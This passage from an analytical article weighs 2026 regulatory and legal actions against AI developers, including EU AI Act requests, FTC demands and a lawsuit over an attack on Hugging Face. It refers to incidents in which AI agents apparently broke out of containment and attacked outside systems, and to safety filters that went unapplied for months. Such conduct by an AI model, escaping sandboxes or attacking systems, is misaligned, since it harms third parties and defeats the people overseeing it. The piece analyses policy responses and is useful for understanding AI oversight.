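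| EU information requests, from August | AI Act | Both at first, then mainly loss of control | The Commission is assessing replies |
| Lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face | California computer crime law | Loss of control | OpenAI rejects the claim |
| FTC demands, October | Federal investigative powers | Probably loss of control, given the recent incidents | The agency is seeking documents |

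Judging by the number of cases, legal pressure in 2026 appears to have concerned loss of control more often than misuse. But the misuse case had by far the largest known effect on a product. The Commerce Department acted within days of the executive order and did not have to publish its reasons, while more than three months after the first European requests, none had led to a restriction. A developer that mainly fears a sudden interruption to sales could reasonably prioritize its filters.

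The possible EU fines could change that calculation. Suppose a withdrawal costs a company $10 million in profit a week, or about $26 million over 18 days. If the company has €20 billion in turnover and one euro is worth one dollar, the maximum EU fine is about 23 times as large. A 5% chance of that fine would therefore cost the company slightly more on average than the 18-day withdrawal. The Commission might impose much less than the maximum, and a company that trusted Scannell's reading of the research exemption might put the chance of a fine over testing close to zero.

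These cases are too few and too closely connected to establish a general pattern. The lawsuit, the later European questions and probably the FTC demands followed the same break-ins, so they are not independent evidence of how regulators would act in a year with fewer incidents. Most of the cases also involve OpenAI or Anthropic, which have disclosed more about their incidents than many competitors. The Scientific Panel's experts worry that many incidents go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny, and regulators cannot easily act on those.

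Publicity probably affects misuse cases too. Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months, but the failure had no identified victim comparable to Hugging Face. How officials respond to a failure like that would show more about their interest in misuse than how they respond to a dramatic attack.

If the Commission does open proceedings, companies will learn more from its stated grounds than from the number of investigations. A case over weak sandboxes would encourage companies to spend on containment, which officials can inspect fairly easily. A case over inadequate assessment of models' tendencies would give companies a stronger reason to fund research into why agents attack, but the Commission would have to show what an adequate assessment looks like.
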